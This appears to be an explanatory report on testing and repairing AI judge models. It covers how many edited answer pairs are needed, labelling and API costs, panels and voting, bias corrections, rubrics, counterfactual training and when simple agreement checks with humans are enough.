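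Hand checks after deployment are poor at finding rare misses. If people read 300 outputs that the judge passed and find no violations, the true violation rate among such outputs could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of outputs read). To lower that limit to 0.01%, they would have to read 30,000 outputs and again find none. Developers therefore also need to plant known violations among the outputs and count how many the judge flags.

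### How many edited pairs are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to estimate substance sensitivity, the share of substance edits that change the verdict. The number of edited pairs needed for a margin of error E at 95% confidence is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected sensitivity. For p = 0.5 and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 pairs. If 48 of the 96 verdicts change, the true sensitivity is probably between 40% and 60%. That is enough to distinguish Llama 4 Scout (9% in Chen and colleagues' test) from Claude Haiku 4.5 (56%). It isn't enough to rank two similar judges, because the margin on a difference between two such estimates is about 14 points if they come from separate sets of pairs.

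An average over different errors can hide a judge's weaknesses, so the developer may want a separate estimate for each type of edit and each topic. The table shows how quickly the number of pairs grows.

| What the developer wants to estimate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| One sensitivity, within 10 points | 96 |
| One sensitivity, within 5 points | 384 |
| Three types of substance edit on four topics, each within 10 points | 1,152 |
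| The same, with 95% confidence that all 12 estimates are within 10 points | about 2,460 |

The last row is larger because any of the 12 separate 95% intervals could miss its true value. If the estimates are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one does.

Testing three surface cues on the same four topics, with 96 pairs for each combination of cue and topic, takes another 1,152 pairs, for a total of 2,304. The estimates of invariance, the share of control edits that leave the verdict unchanged, will be more precise. If the judge keeps about 95% of its verdicts, 96 pairs give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

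The developer also has to write more edits than this, because some will be unusable. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 246 of 288 substance edits and 96 of 190 control edits were usable. At those rates, the developer would need about 3,630 candidates to get 2,304 usable pairs. If three people label every candidate and each label takes a minute, the labeling would take about 180 hours.

Running the judge costs far less. Judging both versions of 2,304 items three times takes 13,824 calls. At 1,000 input tokens per call and the price of $5 per million that Norman and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6, the input would cost about $70. Long reasoning would raise the total, but human labour would probably still be the main expense.

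Reusing the same originals saves work but makes the estimates less precise. If the developer makes four edits to each original, and the judge's responses to those four have a correlation of 0.3, then 96 pairs give about the same precision as 51 independent pairs. The developer also can't use any pairs for the final estimate that were used to improve the judge's prompt. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests reserving 20% to 30% of items for the final test, so a final test with 96 pairs would require 320 to 480 in total.

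*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the research organization RAND that generates both kinds of edit. Dev and colleagues tried it on four judges, with 10 items per test for three benchmarks and 16 for transcripts of AI agents. When a model altered the transcripts so that the agents broke a rule, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the 16 correctly, and the other three judges got 14 each. Dev and colleagues suggest that Opus misses more subtle violations, but a difference of three transcripts could easily be chance.

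They limited their samples partly because of the cost of model calls and partly to keep the human review manageable. In that review, a person had to correct 14 of the 16 altered transcripts before they could serve as tests, mainly because the editing model's safety restrictions interfered with the edits.

### Repairs that improve agreement or consistency

Once a test finds a weakness, developers can try to repair the judge. Most repairs make its verdicts more stable or closer to human ones, but neither effect shows that the judge has become better at detecting errors.

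The simplest repair is to judge each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which methods based on swapping the answers raised consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. But swapping can't correct a judge that prefers the worse answer in both orders. Mukherjee and Sitaram showed 50 judges each pair of misleading answers in both orders, and the judges still agreed with people less than half the time.

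Panels can improve agreement too. Baltes and colleagues describe a study of app reviews in which a majority vote of three models did slightly better than the best single model. Whether a panel detects more errors depends on how it combines the verdicts. Suppose three judges have the average invariance and sensitivity from Chen and colleagues' experiment, give the same verdict on an original, and respond to edits independently.

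| When the panel changes its verdict | Response to substance edits | Response to control edits |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge, for comparison | 32% | 5.5% |
| At least two of three judges change theirs | 24% | 0.9% |
| Any of the three changes its verdict | 68% | 16% |

Majority voting makes this panel more stable but less sensitive, because most judges miss most of the errors. A panel that responds to any single judge catches twice as many errors, but makes about three times as many unwanted changes. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so the differences would be smaller. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes a useful check for this, which measures how strongly judges' errors correlate and how much voting helps.

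Developers can also correct the scores statistically. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses regression models to estimate a judge's biases while answering the evaluation's main question. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a similar framework that also reduces biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers from the judge's own model family. These corrections can make a comparison between models fairer, but they can't reveal an error in an individual answer if the error didn't affect the judge's score.

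Asking a judge to reason before giving a verdict has had mixed results. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, asking for rationales made no consistent difference. In a study of research proposals, longer reasoning consistently helped only Claude Fable 5. These studies measured agreement with human preferences, so they don't show whether reasoning makes a judge more sensitive to changes in substance.

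### Repairs that help a judge notice errors

The clearest evidence is for rubrics with criteria about specific facts. When Farrow and colleagues removed such criteria, far more of the hardest medical errors left the score unchanged. A detailed rubric can therefore help a judge catch errors it would otherwise miss, at least those the rubric's writers anticipated. The judging method can be simple. Dev and colleagues' page on RAND's tool cites studies in which a simple rubric-based judge matched or outperformed more complex ones.

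Adding score levels may not help. All seven judges in Chen and colleagues' pilot used at least seven different grades, but some used most of them so rarely that only two to nine cut-offs were usable. In Dev and colleagues' tests, judges looked much less reliable when scoring essays from 1 to 6 than when answering yes-or-no questions about safety, partly because only an exact match counted as correct. Their average errors on the essays were less than half a point.

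Training can also help a judge notice particular errors. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained a judge to reject empty answers. Wang and colleagues trained judges on experts' reasons, which made them more accurate on JudgeBench. But this is only indirect evidence of greater sensitivity, because the wrong answers in JudgeBench can differ from the right ones in many ways.

Counterfactual pairs are a more direct approach. Each pair contains an answer and a minimally edited copy with one error, and training rewards the judge for preferring the original. Since the two are otherwise alike, the judge should gain little from relying on length or style. According to Chen and colleagues, Park and colleagues used such pairs to train judges of text and images to notice errors about what an image shows. Park and colleagues did not test edits that should leave the verdict unchanged. Without such a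 test, developers can't tell whether a trained judge has learned to recognize errors or to detect signs of editing.

RM-Bench has nine pairs of answers for each prompt. The correct answer is more elaborate in three, plainer in three and in the same style in three, so style does not predict which answer is correct. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of pairs in which the correct answer is more elaborate, 80% in which the styles match and 35% in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but the separate figures show that it often prefers a more elaborate answer even when that answer is wrong. A judge that responded only to content would score about the same on all three kinds of pair.

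The design needs six answers per prompt instead of two. A reward model scores each answer separately, so six scores are enough for all nine comparisons. An AI judge that compares answers two at a time needs 18 calls to make each comparison in both orders. Crossing content with style improves the test but doesn't repair the judge. Developers could also train on crossed pairs, though RM-Bench's results don't show how much that would help.

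### When plain agreement testing is enough

Few developers have the resources to test every candidate judge this thoroughly, but less demanding checks can narrow the list first. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened five judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students before asking any experts for labels. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared local judges with commercial ones, and tested whether judges favoured their own model family. They found that some of the coach's answers had been cut off, and that one judge reported hallucinations that the others did not.

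Choosing a judge by comparing it with other judges is riskier. If the commercial judges share a mistake, the screen can reject a local judge that doesn't make it. The screen also passes a judge on a given measure unless the data show a clear difference from the commercial judges, so passing is easier when the sample is small. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree and still be wrong. They propose a final comparison with experts but have not yet done it.

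For some uses, agreement on a representative sample is enough. It works for matters of taste, such as which story a group of readers will prefer, as long as the new stories resemble the labeled ones. Agreement testing is also reasonable during early development, when a wrong verdict does little harm and someone will check the result before relying on it. It can also help a developer estimate how often a model breaks a rule, if the developer corrects the judge's count with accurate labels on a fresh random sample and violations aren't too rare.

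A judge that picks out transcripts for people to read needs somewhat more testing, because the reviewers will catch its false alarms but won't see the transcripts it misses.

Testing only for agreement with humans is not enough when a judge blocks individual answers, supports a claim that a model is safe or supplies rewards in training. In these cases a systematic error can do so much harm that a few weeks of labelling are well worth the effort. When a judge supplies rewards, developers also have to repeat the edit tests on the trained model's latest outputs.
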